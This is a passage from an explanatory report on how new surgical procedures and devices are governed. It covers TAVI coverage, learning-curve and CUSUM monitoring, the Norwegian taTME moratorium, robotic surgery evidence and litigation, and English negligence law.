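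In joint comments, the three main specialist societies credited the existing rules with establishing an evidence-based framework through national registries (ACC, SCAI and STS, 2026). Two of the three run the registry, so they have an interest in keeping it, but they are probably right about its value. Patient advocates disagreed about the conditions. The Alliance for Aging Research called them outdated and wanted Medicare to cover every use the FDA had approved (*Public Comment on Proposed National Coverage Determination for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, 2026). The National Center for Health Research opposed any coverage for patients without symptoms, because it did not think EARLY TAVR had shown a benefit that mattered to those patients (*NCHR Comments on The National Coverage Analysis for Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*, 2026).

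Medicare's final decision in September kept the central change. Medicare now covers the procedure for patients with symptoms without requiring further evidence, but covers it for patients without symptoms only if evidence collection continues, according to Zenopa's *CMS Extends TAVR Medicare Coverage in Win for Edwards* (2026).

Focusing on the newest group makes sense because trials have already shown that TAVI helps people with symptoms. But it is still unclear how long the valves last in either group. If hospitals stop reporting on patients with symptoms, researchers will lose track of many people whose valves are now old enough that they might fail.

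### Why staging was possible

Much of the staging depended on money. Edwards needed FDA approval for each new group of patients, and each approval opened a larger market, so it had a strong reason to pay for the next PARTNER trial. Analysts quoted by Zenopa value the world market at more than $7 billion. When an operation uses ordinary instruments, no company has such a reason to pay for trials. Because only a few companies made the valves, it was also practical to record every valve in one registry.

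The price of the valve also gave payers control. A hospital could not quietly absorb the cost of hundreds of valves. A surgeon who changes an operation, by contrast, can often bill it under an existing code, as Australian surgeons did with keyhole gallbladder removal, so the payer doesn't know that anything has changed. Where patients are spread across many insurers, no single insurer has as much influence as Medicare had over TAVI or the NHS has in England.

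Medical circumstances helped too. Doctors already had scores for predicting who would die after heart surgery, which let regulators and payers separate patients into groups by risk. Deaths and strokes are also easy to count and happen soon enough for a trial to measure. By contrast, patients having an operation on a painful shoulder differ less in what they stand to lose, and the main result is how they feel months later.

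A payer could still use part of the method for ordinary operations. It could give a new operation its own temporary billing code and pay the surgeon only after receiving the patient's results. It would need a way to catch surgeons who used the old code, and someone else would have to fund the trials. But the payer would learn how many patients were having the operation and what happened to them, which is more than anyone knew about keyhole gallbladder surgery in 1990.

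## Learning curves, outcome monitoring and permission to operate

Keyhole gallbladder removal proved to be a sound operation, but many patients suffered injuries while their surgeons were learning it. A hospital therefore needs to know not only whether a procedure works, but also who will operate, how many times they have done it, and whether their results are getting worse.

### Measuring a learning curve

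To measure a learning curve, researchers put a surgeon's cases in date order and look for the point where the results stop improving. One common method keeps a running total of the difference between each operation's length and the surgeon's average. The total rises while operations are slower than average and falls once they are quicker, so its peak marks the end of the early phase. Researchers can do the same with blood loss or complications.

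Estimates of a learning curve's length vary widely, even for one operation. *Defining the learning curve of transanal total mesorectal excision*, by Lau, Choy and colleagues, reviewed seven studies of the bowel cancer operation in which surgeons work partly from below, through the anus. Six of the studies estimated how many cases a surgeon or hospital needed, with results from 5 to 140. Four of the six estimates were between 30 and 50.

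Estimates of the learning curve vary partly because studies measured it differently. Some counted a whole hospital's cases, so a curve of 100 cases shared by four surgeons might mean only 25 each. Some included pioneers who had no training course to attend. The studies also used different outcomes, such as operating time, complications or the quality of the tissue removed.

Operating time is convenient to monitor because every case provides a measurement, but patients care more about complications, which are much harder to track. In the pooled studies, operating time did not clearly improve with experience, perhaps because surgeons went on to take harder cases. The join in the bowel leaked in 15% of patients during the learning phase and 7% afterwards. Researchers would need about 250 patients from each phase to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in one surgeon's record.

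Learning may not explain the whole fall in leaks. A smaller share of the later patients had received chemoradiotherapy before surgery (60% against 79%), which may have made their operations safer. And if researchers use complications to choose where the learning phase ends, results after that point will tend to look better even if the surgeon has learned nothing.

### How a CUSUM chart works

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is also used to monitor a surgeon's results as they come in. It keeps a running score, which goes up after a death and down slightly after a survival. Suppose a death rate of 2% is acceptable and 4% is not. Each outcome changes the score by the logarithm of how much more likely it is at 4% than at 2%:

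- death: ln(0.04/0.02) ≈ +0.69
- survival: ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ −0.02

It takes 34 survivals to offset the effect of one death on the score. The score cannot fall below zero, so a surgeon can't build up credit against later deaths during a long good run. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a set limit. If the limit is 3, it takes at least five deaths to reach it from zero, and five within 27 consecutive patients are enough.

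A surgeon whose true death rate is 2% will occasionally have five deaths that close together by chance. Raising the limit makes such false alarms rarer, but the chart then takes longer to detect a real problem:

| Limit | Average number of patients before a false alarm (true rate 2%) | Average number of patients before an alarm (true rate 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 | About 170 |
| 3 | About 3,600 | About 290 |

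With a limit of 3, a surgeon who does 50 of these operations a year would trigger a false alarm about once every 70 years. A scheme that monitored 100 such surgeons would produce one roughly every nine months. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and suspending a surgeon automatically because of one would be unfair.

Slow detection is a bigger problem. At 50 operations a year, the chart would take nearly six years on average to signal that the death rate had doubled. Simulations in *Debate*, a *BMC Surgery* article, show the same weakness. When the true death rate was 2% instead of the expected 1%, only 32% of the charts were over the limit at patient 200. The charts were much better at detecting a sudden cluster, and six deaths in a row put all of them over the limit.

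The simple chart also assumes that every patient faces the same risk. *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* points out that this makes it unsuitable for a mixture of patients and operations. A surgeon who accepted the sickest patients would set off more alarms, and might start turning them away. A risk-adjusted chart weights each patient's outcome according to their expected risk. On a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, the death of a patient with an expected risk of 2% adds 0.67 to the score, while the death of a patient with an expected risk of 30% adds 0.43.

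### A surgeon charts his own results

Industry had used CUSUM charts since the 1950s. Steiner (2000) traces their first use on a surgeon's results to Marc de Leval, a children's heart surgeon in London, who was studying his own performance.

 

The arterial switch is an operation for newborn babies whose two main arteries leave the heart the wrong way round. The surgeon swaps the arteries and moves the small vessels that feed the heart muscle. de Leval, Francois and colleagues (1994), in *Analysis of a cluster of surgical failures*, describe the 104 operations he performed between 1987 and 1993. One of the first 52 babies died, then seven of the next 16. On the chart described above, starting from zero, those seven deaths would have produced these scores:

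| Patient who died | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 53 | 0.69 |
| 55 | 1.37 |
| 59 | 2.00 |
| 63 | 2.63 |
| 64 | 3.32 (alarm) |
| 67 | 3.97 |
| 68 | 4.67 |

De Leval's team analysed the deaths afterwards with a slightly different chart, which compared rates of 2% and 5%. It would have given a mild alert at patient 59 and an alarm at patient 64. The team also counted near misses, in which a baby had to go back on the heart-lung machine after a first attempt to come off it. Because near misses are more common than deaths, counting both would have moved the alert forward to patient 49, before the cluster began, and the alarm to patient 59, before four of the seven deaths.

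De Leval had sensed trouble without a chart. He visited another hospital after patient 55 died and again after patient 64, and changed his technique, partly by using one drug less often. The later analysis suggested that the drug had protected his patients. A chart can show that something is wrong but not what to change. After patient 68 he retrained by copying every detail of another surgeon's routine, and one of his next 36 patients died.

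Chance is a poor explanation for the cluster. At a true death rate of 2%, the probability of seven deaths in 16 patients is about one in 100 million. That figure is too low, because the team picked out those 16 patients after seeing the deaths, but a fair calculation would still give a very small probability. The evidence that retraining solved the problem is weaker. One death in 36 is compatible with a true rate as high as 15%, and results usually improve after an exceptionally bad run even without retraining.

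The cluster also made it hard to tell parents what the risk was. Before patient 65, de Leval could truthfully have said that four of his last ten patients had died (40%), or six of his last 64 (9%). The cluster began after 52 operations, so no rule about a surgeon's first cases would have prevented it. A hospital therefore needs to keep checking a surgeon's results after giving permission to operate.

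### Limiting harm while surgeons learn

Surgeons can make some of their early mistakes on a simulator instead of on patients. In 2002 Seymour and colleagues reported a trial in which 16 trainee surgeons had either ordinary training or extra practice on a virtual-reality simulator. When they removed part of a gallbladder's attachments in a real patient, those with the extra practice made about one-sixth as many errors. The trial was small and measured errors, not how patients fared. Simulators can't teach surgeons to handle a problem nobody has discovered yet.

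In proctoring, someone experienced attends a surgeon's first cases. The Royal College of Surgeons of England recommends that the hospital authorise this person to step in if needed. In transanal surgery, for example, the surgeon closes the bowel below the tumour with a purse-string suture, a stitch pulled tight like a drawstring. If it fails, cancer cells may escape. *Oncological outcomes after transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer* reports that the suture failed in four of 25 early operations in an English training scheme, and the trainers corrected all four.

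Proctoring may end too soon, though. van Oostendorp, Belgers and colleagues (2020), in *Locoregional recurrences after transanal total mesorectal excision of rectal cancer during implementation*, followed the first ten patients at each of 12 Dutch centres, where a proctor assisted with the first five. Cancer came back in the pelvis in four of the 60 patients treated with a proctor and eight of the 60 treated next. The difference could be due to chance, but van Oostendorp and colleagues recommend proctoring more than ten cases and continuing until independent assessors judge from video that the surgeon is competent.

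Minimum volume requirements keep surgeons in practice with a procedure and reduce the number who have to learn it. If a surgeon needs 40 cases to become proficient, 20 surgeons will treat 800 patients while learning, but four will treat 160. But patients may have to travel further, as with heart valve procedures.

Credentialing can draw on all of these. A hospital might require simulator practice and a set number of supervised cases before it lets a surgeon operate alone. Counting cases is easy, but people learn at different speeds, so assessing how well the surgeon operates is a better test. It costs more because experts have to watch the operations.

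### Lapco

England tried this nationally with Lapco, a training programme that taught keyhole bowel surgery to specialists who already did open bowel surgery. Experienced surgeons supervised and scored the trainees' keyhole operations, and assessors judged recordings of the trainees' work before signing them off.

In 2022 Hanna and colleagues compared 108 Lapco surgeons with other English surgeons over the three years before and after training. Lapco surgeons increased the share of their operations done by keyhole surgery by 38 percentage points, 21 points more than the other surgeons did. Their patients' 30-day death rate also fell by 1.6 points more than that of the other surgeons' patients, and their 90-day death rate by 2.3 points more.

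The Lapco programme very probably helped surgeons take up keyhole surgery. The fall in deaths is weaker evidence of its effect, because nobody assigned surgeons to Lapco at random, and those who joined may have been improving for other reasons. The randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between keyhole and open surgery, so a switch to keyhole surgery would not by itself explain the fall. Still, Lapco shows that a health service can train many established specialists in a new technique without an obvious rise in deaths.

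### Norway stops an operation

A Norwegian hospital first used the transanal operation in October 2014, and six others followed. National guidelines said in 2017 that surgeons should use it only in prospective clinical trials. *Lack of a national overview of patients who underwent taTME* (2022), by Ukom, the government body that investigates patient safety, found that only one of the seven hospitals had set up a trial protocol. None had applied to a research ethics committee.

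The national bowel cancer registry had no field for recording the new technique, so it could not have revealed a problem with it. Surgeons discovered the problem almost by coincidence, according to Ukom. Because the Radium Hospital in Oslo treated most patients in the region whose rectal cancer had come back, its surgeons noticed in early 2018 that several of these patients had recently had the transanal operation.

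Early figures in *Norwegian moratorium on transanal total mesorectal excision*, by Larsen, Pfeffer and Kørner, show that cancer had come back in the pelvis in at least ten patients (9.5%), after a median of 11 months, compared with 3.4% after the standard operation. The recurrences often grew quickly and in several places at once. Surgeons agreed to stop using the transanal procedure in October 2018, before the full national audit. The audit, published in December 2019 as *Transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal cancer has been suspended in Norway*, covered all 157 patients, 12 of whom had a recurrence. It estimated that the recurrence rate would reach 11.6% by 2.4 years after surgery, against 2.4% in the comparison group.

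In April 2020 the regional medical directors decided against introducing the operation in Norway because the evidence was inadequate, according to Ukom's *Maintaining patient safety with new surgical and invasive methods*. Most of the patients had been told only verbally that the method was still under development.

A CUSUM chart of deaths soon after surgery would probably not have shown this. On a chart of recurrences, each result would have taken about a year to appear, while surgeons went on operating.

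### Technique or inexperience?

The audit team blamed the technique for the recurrences. Several came late in the series, when surgeons should have been past the worst of the learning curve. The surgeons at the four main hospitals also had experience in related operations and had trained at workshops in England and Spain.

Van Oostendorp and colleagues reply that those four hospitals did only 152 operations over four years, an average of 38 each, or about ten a year. If the learning curve lasts 40 cases, even the late Norwegian patients were mostly within it. Their own results also suggest that inexperience raises the risk of recurrence. At four busier Dutch centres, cancer came back in 15% of the first ten patients at each centre, 4.2% of the next 30 and 3.8% of later patients.

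The Dutch figures don't clearly show that the extra risk of recurrence ends after ten cases. The first group contained only 40 patients, six of whom had a recurrence, and later patients had probably had less time for their cancer to return. If the extra risk does end after ten cases, inexperience is also harder to blame for the late recurrences in Norway.

The best evidence since then comes from a randomised trial at 16 Chinese centres, which Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Transanal vs Laparoscopic Total Mesorectal Excision and 3-Year Disease-Free Survival*. Each surgical team had already done at least 50 transanal operations and expected to do 30 a year, and a committee had reviewed videos of its work. Among the 1,089 patients analysed, cancer came back in the pelvis within three years in 3.6% of those who had transanal surgery and 4.4% of those who had keyhole surgery. *Association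 of Transanal Total Mesorectal Excision With Local Recurrence of Rectal Cancer* found that 96% of 608 patients at eight busy Canadian hospitals were free of pelvic recurrence at three years.

These results make it unlikely that the operation is inherently worse at controlling cancer. But the Chinese trial excluded beginners, so it can't show how safe the operation is while surgeons learn it. In England, where most of the surgeons performing it had no structured mentoring, the recurrence rate among 478 patients was 7.3%. A failed purse-string suture was the strongest predictor of recurrence.

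The two explanations are compatible. The technique creates a way for cancer cells to escape, and inexperienced surgeons are probably less able to prevent this. Surgeons have since modified the operation. Centres in COLOR III, an international randomised trial, add a second stitch and wash out the bowel. BJS Academy's *Transanal total mesorectal excision versus laparoscopic total mesorectal excision* (2026) summarises the trial's early results, which show similar complication rates and fewer switches to open surgery with the transanal operation (1% against 17%). ReachMD reports that the trial's three-year recurrence results are still to come.

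### Should the gate attach to the procedure, the surgeon or the hospital?

Restricting the procedure makes sense if even experienced teams get worse results with it than with the standard operation. If experienced teams do well but beginners don't, it is better to restrict who may operate. Restricting which hospitals may offer the procedure makes sense if a surgeon's results depend heavily on the team, the equipment and the care on the ward.

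Studies suggest that the surgeon's own experience matters more in some operations than in others. In 2003 Birkmeyer and colleagues examined eight operations in about 474,000 American Medicare patients and found that hospitals that did more of an operation had lower death rates. Surgeons' own experience explained all of this advantage for aortic valve replacement, but only about a quarter of it for lung surgery. Huckman and Pisano (2006) studied heart surgeons who worked at more than one hospital. A surgeon's results at one hospital improved with recent practice there, but not significantly with practice elsewhere, which suggests that some of the skill belongs to the team.

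To settle the question for a new operation, a registry would have to record who operated, where, which version of the operation they used and how many they had done before. Researchers could then compare surgeons within a hospital and follow surgeons who moved between hospitals. They would still need to adjust for experienced surgeons taking on harder cases.

A trial could test the gates directly. Some randomly chosen hospitals would let surgeons operate alone after five proctored cases, while the others would wait until independent assessors had passed the surgeons. Detecting a fall in recurrence from 10% to 4% would take at least 280 patients in each group, and more if results varied much between hospitals. Norway's 157 patients would have been too few, so several countries would have to run the trial together.

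## Robotic surgery: an approved device and unreviewed operations

Surgeons use the da Vinci robot, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, for dozens of operations. The FDA examined the machine before it went on sale, but for most of those operations nobody had to show that it helped patients.

### One clearance, many operations

The judgment in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Owens, 2017), a lawsuit over an operation done with the da Vinci robot, dates the robot's first use to 1997. The FDA cleared the robot for some operations in 2000 and for removing the prostate in 2001. The agency cleared it as "substantially equivalent" to devices already on sale, so Intuitive had to show that the robot could do the job of existing keyhole equipment about as safely, but not that patients did better with it.

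Clearances for surgical robots cover broad fields of surgery. *Embracing robotic surgery in low- and middle-income countries* lists seven fields, from heart surgery to gynaecology, and counts nearly 70 representative uses of da Vinci systems. Under the practice-of-medicine exemption, surgeons can also use the robots for operations outside the clearances.

In February 2019 the FDA warned about robotic surgery for breast and cervical cancer. It said it had generally judged surgical robots by complications in the first 30 days, which is too soon to see whether a cancer has come back.

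### How hospitals took it up

Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick (2020), in *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures*, followed 169,404 patients at 73 Michigan hospitals. The share of general surgery done with a robot rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. For groin hernia repair it rose from 0.7% to 28.8%, although there was little evidence that using a robot helped and not much reason to expect it to.

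The use of surgical robots has kept growing. *Procedure-specific outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass* reports that surgeons used a robot for 8.6% of these obesity operations in 2015 and 44% in 2024. Worldwide, surgeons did more than 2.68 million robotic operations in 2024, according to *Robotic-assisted surgery* (2025), a guide from the Royal College of Surgeons of England. More than 150 British hospitals now have access to a robot.

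Competition seems to have driven many purchases. Sheetz and colleagues cite research in which patients were two to five times as likely to have robotic surgery where hospitals competed strongly for them. Hospitals also advertised their robots as soon as they had them.

Once a hospital owns an expensive machine, it has a reason to use it widely. In the 23 Michigan hospitals that started robotic surgery during the study, it rose from 3.1% of operations in the first year to 13.1% in the fourth. Surgeons could mostly choose which operations to use the robot for, so one purchase made many new operations possible at once. Sheetz and colleagues suggest that Medicare pay for robotic surgery only if hospitals collect data on it, as Medicare has done for stents in the arteries of the neck. That could be hard to enforce, because billing records don't reliably show whether the surgeon used a robot.

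### Rectal cancer

The rectum lies deep in the narrow pelvis, where ordinary keyhole instruments are awkward to use, so a robot could plausibly help. *Effect of Robotic-Assisted vs Conventional Laparoscopic Surgery on Risk of Conversion* (Jayne, Pigazzi and Marshall, 2017) reports the ROLARR trial, which randomly assigned 471 patients to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 8.1% of the robotic operations and 12.2% of the ordinary keyhole operations, a difference that could be due to chance.

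To take part, surgeons had to have performed at least 30 operations on the rectum, including at least ten robotic and ten ordinary keyhole ones. Corrigan, Marshall and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, found that this was too few, because surgeons were still learning to use the robot during the trial. They estimated how the comparison between the two techniques changed with experience. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means switching was equally likely with either technique, and a ratio below 1 means it was less likely with the robot.

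| Surgeon's previous robotic operations | Odds ratio for switching to open surgery | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

The pattern makes sense, but the whole trial had only 47 switches, so the estimates are imprecise. The trial also didn't assign surgeons' experience at random, so those with 100 robotic operations may have been better surgeons to begin with.

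A later and larger Chinese trial, REAL, supports the idea that the robot helps in difficult cases. It included only tumours in the middle and lower rectum. Surgeons switched to open surgery in 1.7% of robotic operations and 3.9% of ordinary keyhole ones, according to *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer*. Results published in 2025 showed that, within three years, cancer had returned in or near the pelvis in 1.6% of patients who had robotic surgery and 4.0% of those who had keyhole surgery.

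Results from ordinary practice are more mixed. *Short-term outcomes in robotic-assisted versus conventional laparoscopic surgery for rectal cancer*, a population study, found that surgeons switched to open surgery less often with the robot (9.1%, versus 16.1% with conventional laparoscopy). Cancer reached the edge of the removed tissue about equally often (6.5% and 5.9%), and robotic operations took about 37 minutes longer.

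### Cervical cancer

In 2018 Ramirez and colleagues reported a trial of 631 women with early cervical cancer who had either open or minimally invasive surgery to remove the womb and the tissue around it. After four and a half years, 86% of the minimally invasive group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 96.5% of the open group. Surgeons had already been using the minimally invasive operation for years, partly because women recovered faster from it.

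This trial shows that the minimally invasive approach was worse, but it can't show whether the robot made any difference, because about 84% of the minimally invasive operations were ordinary keyhole surgery. Researchers still often cite it as evidence against robots. An American cohort study by Melamed and colleagues, published alongside the trial, is more informative about robots because surgeons used one in about four-fifths of the minimally invasive operations. It also found more deaths within four years after minimally invasive surgery than after open surgery (9.1% against 5.3%), so the robot evidently did not remove the danger, whatever caused it.

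### Gallbladders again

Keyhole gallbladder removal was already safe and familiar when surgeons began to do it with a robot. Kalata, Thumma and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, examined about a million American Medicare patients who had their gallbladders removed between 2010 and 2019. The share of these operations done with a robot rose from 0.1% to 5.2%. Within a year of the operation, 0.7% of patients who had robotic surgery needed further surgery to repair a bile duct injury, compared with 0.2% of those who had ordinary keyhole surgery.

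Surgeons might have chosen the robot for harder cases. To allow for this, Kalata and colleagues made use of differences in how fast regions had adopted robots. A patient in a region with many robotic operations is more likely to have one, for reasons that have little to do with how ill she is. This analysis still found more injuries with the robot (0.4%) than without it (0.2%), but the gap was smaller. It amounts to about one extra injury for every 500 patients, compared with one for every 200 in the first estimate.

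The patients who had robotic surgery were also less likely to have an inflamed gallbladder, so they don't look like harder cases. But insurance records don't show how severe the inflammation was, or when a surgeon had to abandon the robot.

Inexperience probably explains much of the difference. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* estimates that a surgeon needs 300 to 450 robotic operations to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. In its Medicare data, 87% of the surgeons had done fewer than ten. The estimate is rough because the data covered only 15,145 robotic operations, enough for at most 50 surgeons to have reached 300. The records also left out younger patients, on whom many of the surgeons would have operated.

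Experienced surgeons seem to do much better. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review, cites later studies of 4,000 to 5,000 robotic operations with major injuries in 0.1% or fewer. These results suggest that the robot can be safe for this operation, but they don't justify the earlier injuries. Kalata and colleagues mention that some surgeons may use gallbladder removals to practise with the robot before trying harder operations. Those patients would then bear a risk for the benefit of other patients, and they should at least know that.

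### Two supervised cases

Robot makers and hospitals have set most of the training standards. Intuitive required surgeons to do two proctored operations, and each hospital then made its own credentialing rules. In Washington State, Harrison Medical Center let surgeons operate alone after those two cases, while another hospital required three and a third required four. Experts testified in the Taylor case that surgeons gain confidence with the robot only after 150 to 250 procedures.

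In September 2008 Scott Bildsten, a urologist at Harrison, did his first unsupervised robotic operation. The patient, Fred Taylor, had prostate cancer. Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid patients with a body mass index of at least 30 or previous surgery on the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. Intuitive also instructed surgeons to tilt patients steeply head-down, but Bildsten did not do this because of Taylor's weight.

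Taylor suffered a tear in the rectum, and the surgeons switched to open surgery to repair it. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and died about four years later. His family settled with the doctors and the hospital, but a jury found that Intuitive had given Bildsten adequate warnings.

In February 2017 the Washington Supreme Court threw out that verdict and ordered a new trial. Intuitive had relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which the maker of a medical product can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Justice Owens, writing for the majority, held that the maker has a separate duty to warn the hospital that buys the device. State law requires warnings "with the product", and a hospital can't decide who is fit to use a robot without knowing its dangers. By comparison, Owens wrote, an aircraft maker would not give the manual only to the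 pilots. The court also ruled that a maker can be liable for inadequate warnings even if it took reasonable care.

Justice Madsen agreed in her dissent that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but argued that only the hospital could sue for a breach of it. Some lawyers criticized the decision more strongly. *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) called it an unwarranted expansion of the law, and Yeary (2017) complained that the court had cited no precedent.

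The majority's reasoning fits the way hospitals control the use of robots. But a warning to Harrison might not have saved Taylor, since his surgeon had the same warnings and operated anyway. For the warning to help, the hospital would have had to turn it into rules, for example by barring surgeons from operating on very heavy patients in their first cases.

Intuitive has faced many other claims, including a large group over electrically heated scissors that patients said had leaked current and burned nearby organs. In early 2014 the company recorded a charge of about $67 million to resolve claims, most of which never reached a verdict. Settlements compensate patients but rarely establish whether the machine, the surgeon or the training was at fault.

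### The death of Stephen Pettitt

In early 2015 Stephen Pettitt, a 69-year-old music teacher, had a robotic operation to repair a heart valve at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle. According to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Robotic surgery and the coroner*, Pettitt knew it would be the hospital's first. It was also the first in Britain. The surgeon had watched four such operations in the United States and practised on the robot without supervision. Medical Technology's *Making robotic surgery safe* reports that the surgeon had turned down opportunities for more training.

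Two proctors attended, one for the surgery and one for the anaesthetic, but both left before the end. The surgeon misaligned stitches and could not position a supporting ring, and Pettitt bled heavily. The team had no plan for switching to conventional surgery, and the resulting delay damaged his heart further. He died days later of multiple organ failure. An expert told the inquest that Pettitt would have had a 99% chance of surviving the conventional operation.

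A coroner decides how someone died but can't rule on who is legally liable. Karen Dilks, the Newcastle coroner, concluded in November 2018 that the death was a direct consequence of the operation and its complications, and happened "in part, because the operation was undertaken with robotic assistance". She also noted the "absence of any benchmark" for training in new procedures (Tou, *Setting a benchmark in surgical training*, 2019). In January 2019 she sent the Royal College of Surgeons a report on preventing future deaths (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *Stephen Pettitt*, 2019). The hospital trust dismissed the surgeon.

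One death can't show that robotic valve repair is too dangerous. But a hospital could have spotted most of these problems beforehand by asking who had trained the surgeon, how long the proctors would stay and what the team would do if the robot failed.

RCS England published general guidance on surgical innovation in May 2019. More than six years later, its *New guidance demands robust training and governance* (2025) reported that the NHS still had no minimum training requirements for robotic surgery. The College recommends about 30 hours on a simulator or in a laboratory, then ten proctored operations, or five for surgeons who have completed a robotic fellowship. A local committee would approve each surgeon for independent practice and review the results. The College calls its numbers indicative because long-term evidence is sparse.

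The proctor supervising an operation can't always step in when something goes wrong. British surgeons sometimes need a proctor from Europe or the United States, who can advise but can't legally operate. The College has asked the General Medical Council, which registers doctors, to offer these proctors temporary registration so that they can take over if needed.

### The case for the robot, and NICE's conditions

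The case for the robot is strongest where ordinary keyhole surgery is hard. For prostate removal, RCS England considers the evidence sufficient and cites less blood loss, shorter hospital stays and a lower risk of leaving cancer at the cut edge. *Impact of Robotic Assistance on Minimally Invasive Surgery* covered 7,168 operations for aggressive types of womb-lining cancer. Surgeons switched to open surgery in 2.7% of the robotic operations and 12% of the ordinary keyhole ones, and patients who had robotic surgery typically went home after one day instead of two. But surgeons chose which patients had the robot, so the two groups of patients may also have differed.

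The robot may also be easier on surgeons, who sit at a console instead of bending over the patient. Experts told NICE that this makes difficult operations more manageable and might let surgeons work for more years. If so, more patients could have keyhole surgery, including very heavy patients and those with several illnesses.

NICE's *Robot-assisted surgery for soft tissue procedures* (2025), originally numbered HTE21, accepted these as potential benefits. It allows the NHS to use five systems (two da Vinci systems, Hugo, Senhance and Versius) for three years while their makers gather evidence. The makers must confirm every year that the work is on schedule, and NICE can withdraw its support if it isn't. The guidance leaves out prostate removal, which is established practice. Before NICE issued the guidance, some hospitals had approved robotic operations by citing guidance on ordinary keyhole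 surgery.

NICE's assessors prioritised 20 comparative studies, only one of them a randomised trial. Thirteen concerned the da Vinci X and Xi, while Hugo, Versius and the da Vinci SP had one each. Results were generally comparable with those of ordinary keyhole surgery, and hospital stays were shorter than after open surgery. Ten further studies, including six randomised trials, had similar findings. Most studies did not clearly report how experienced the surgeons were. The robots raised costs over the first year in every scenario, but could be worth the money if patients eventually gained the equivalent of about five weeks in full health.

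There was little or no evidence on surgeons' comfort, or on whether hospitals did less open surgery after buying a robot. In Michigan, the share of operations done as open surgery fell by 1.6 percentage points a year before hospitals started robotic surgery, and by only 0.4 afterwards. The share done as ordinary keyhole surgery had been rising by 1.3 points a year and began to fall. Robots therefore seem to have replaced a good deal of ordinary keyhole surgery. The decline in open surgery may have slowed because the remaining open operations were the hardest to do any other way.

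NICE's conditions give the makers a reason to pay for research, an incentive that most new operations lack. But many hospitals already own robots and have trained their staff, so withdrawing support after three years would be difficult. NICE advises hospitals to consider the review when agreeing the length of contracts.

Evidence since the guidance has strengthened the case for some uses more than others. *Perioperative outcomes of robotic-assisted vs. conventional laparoscopy for colorectal cancer resection*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found that surgeons using the robot switched to open surgery about 38% less often in colon operations and 56% less often in rectal ones than surgeons using conventional laparoscopy. Complication rates were about the same with either technique. British researchers designed the REINFORCE trial to study what happens when a whole hospital adopts robotic surgery. Hospitals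 in the trial introduce or expand robotic surgery at different times, in a random order. NICE listed the trial among the studies that could inform its next decision.

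## What weight guidance and hospital policies carry in negligence claims

A surgeon who ignores NICE guidance, or a hospital's rules on new procedures, does not usually break the law. But if a patient is injured and sues, the court has to decide what a competent surgeon would have done, and lawyers can offer the guidance or the rules as evidence. The hospital may then have to pay compensation because the surgeon ignored a recommendation that nobody enforced before the operation.

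### The English test

The patient has to prove that the treatment fell below the standard of care (breach) and that this led to the injury (causation). The patient has to show only that each is more than 50% likely, a standard called the balance of probabilities.

English courts judge breach by a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Doctors are not negligent if they follow "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", even if other doctors disagree with it. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) limited this test by allowing a court to reject the supporting experts' opinion if it is illogical.

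The *Bolam* test works well enough for an established operation, because the surgeon can call as witnesses colleagues who do it the same way. The first surgeon to try a new operation has no such colleagues. Judges have not read *Bolam* so strictly as to leave every pioneer without a defence. In *Simms v Simms* (2002), a court allowed doctors to try an untested treatment on two young people with a fatal brain disease. The judge remarked that nobody would have attempted penicillin or heart transplants if *Bolam* had to be fully satisfied first.

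In *Sullivan v Guy's and St Thomas'* (2017), a surgeon had cooled a baby's body during a heart operation in 1998. According to 1 Crown Office Row's *Stephen Miller QC Philip Havers QC and Owain Thomas QC* (2017), the judge found that the profession had not agreed on a correct temperature at the time, so an experienced surgeon could use his own judgment.

*Bolam* can also make new techniques too easy to defend. The test sets no minimum number of supporting doctors, so if only five surgeons in the country use a technique, their testimony that it is proper may be enough. *Bolitho* lets the judge ask whether the five have weighed the risks sensibly. *Regulating innovative treatments* (Keren-Paz, Cockburn and El Haj, 2019) points out that this could help or hurt an innovator, because a judge who looks directly at risks and benefits may approve a treatment that few doctors use, or reject it even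 though those doctors support it. Nobody has measured which outcome is more common.

New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2013) explains, in a note on another case, that the law compares a surgeon with a reasonable one who has the skill to undertake the surgery in question. Inexperience is therefore not an excuse. With a very new operation, though, there may be no fully skilled surgeon for the comparison.

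### An anaesthetist's method and a brain surgeon's

In the 1960s and 1970s, an anaesthetist called Kerr lowered patients' blood pressure during ear surgery so that bleeding would not obscure the surgeon's view. He took the upper (systolic) reading, normally about 120, down to 40 and sometimes to 20. He did this more than 1,000 times without apparent harm and published a description of the method. In 1979 the method left a patient called Hepworth with paralysed legs and incontinence.

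The court found for Hepworth in 1995. According to Jones, an anaesthetist who uses a similar method for eye surgery and declares an interest, the court said that the ear operation did not need such low blood pressure and that Kerr had chosen it without consulting the surgeon. It also criticised Kerr for monitoring the patient poorly, even by the standards of 1979, and for making no allowance for the patient's smoking and high blood pressure. The published paper did not help him much, because it contained no scientific data and other anaesthetists had not taken up the method.

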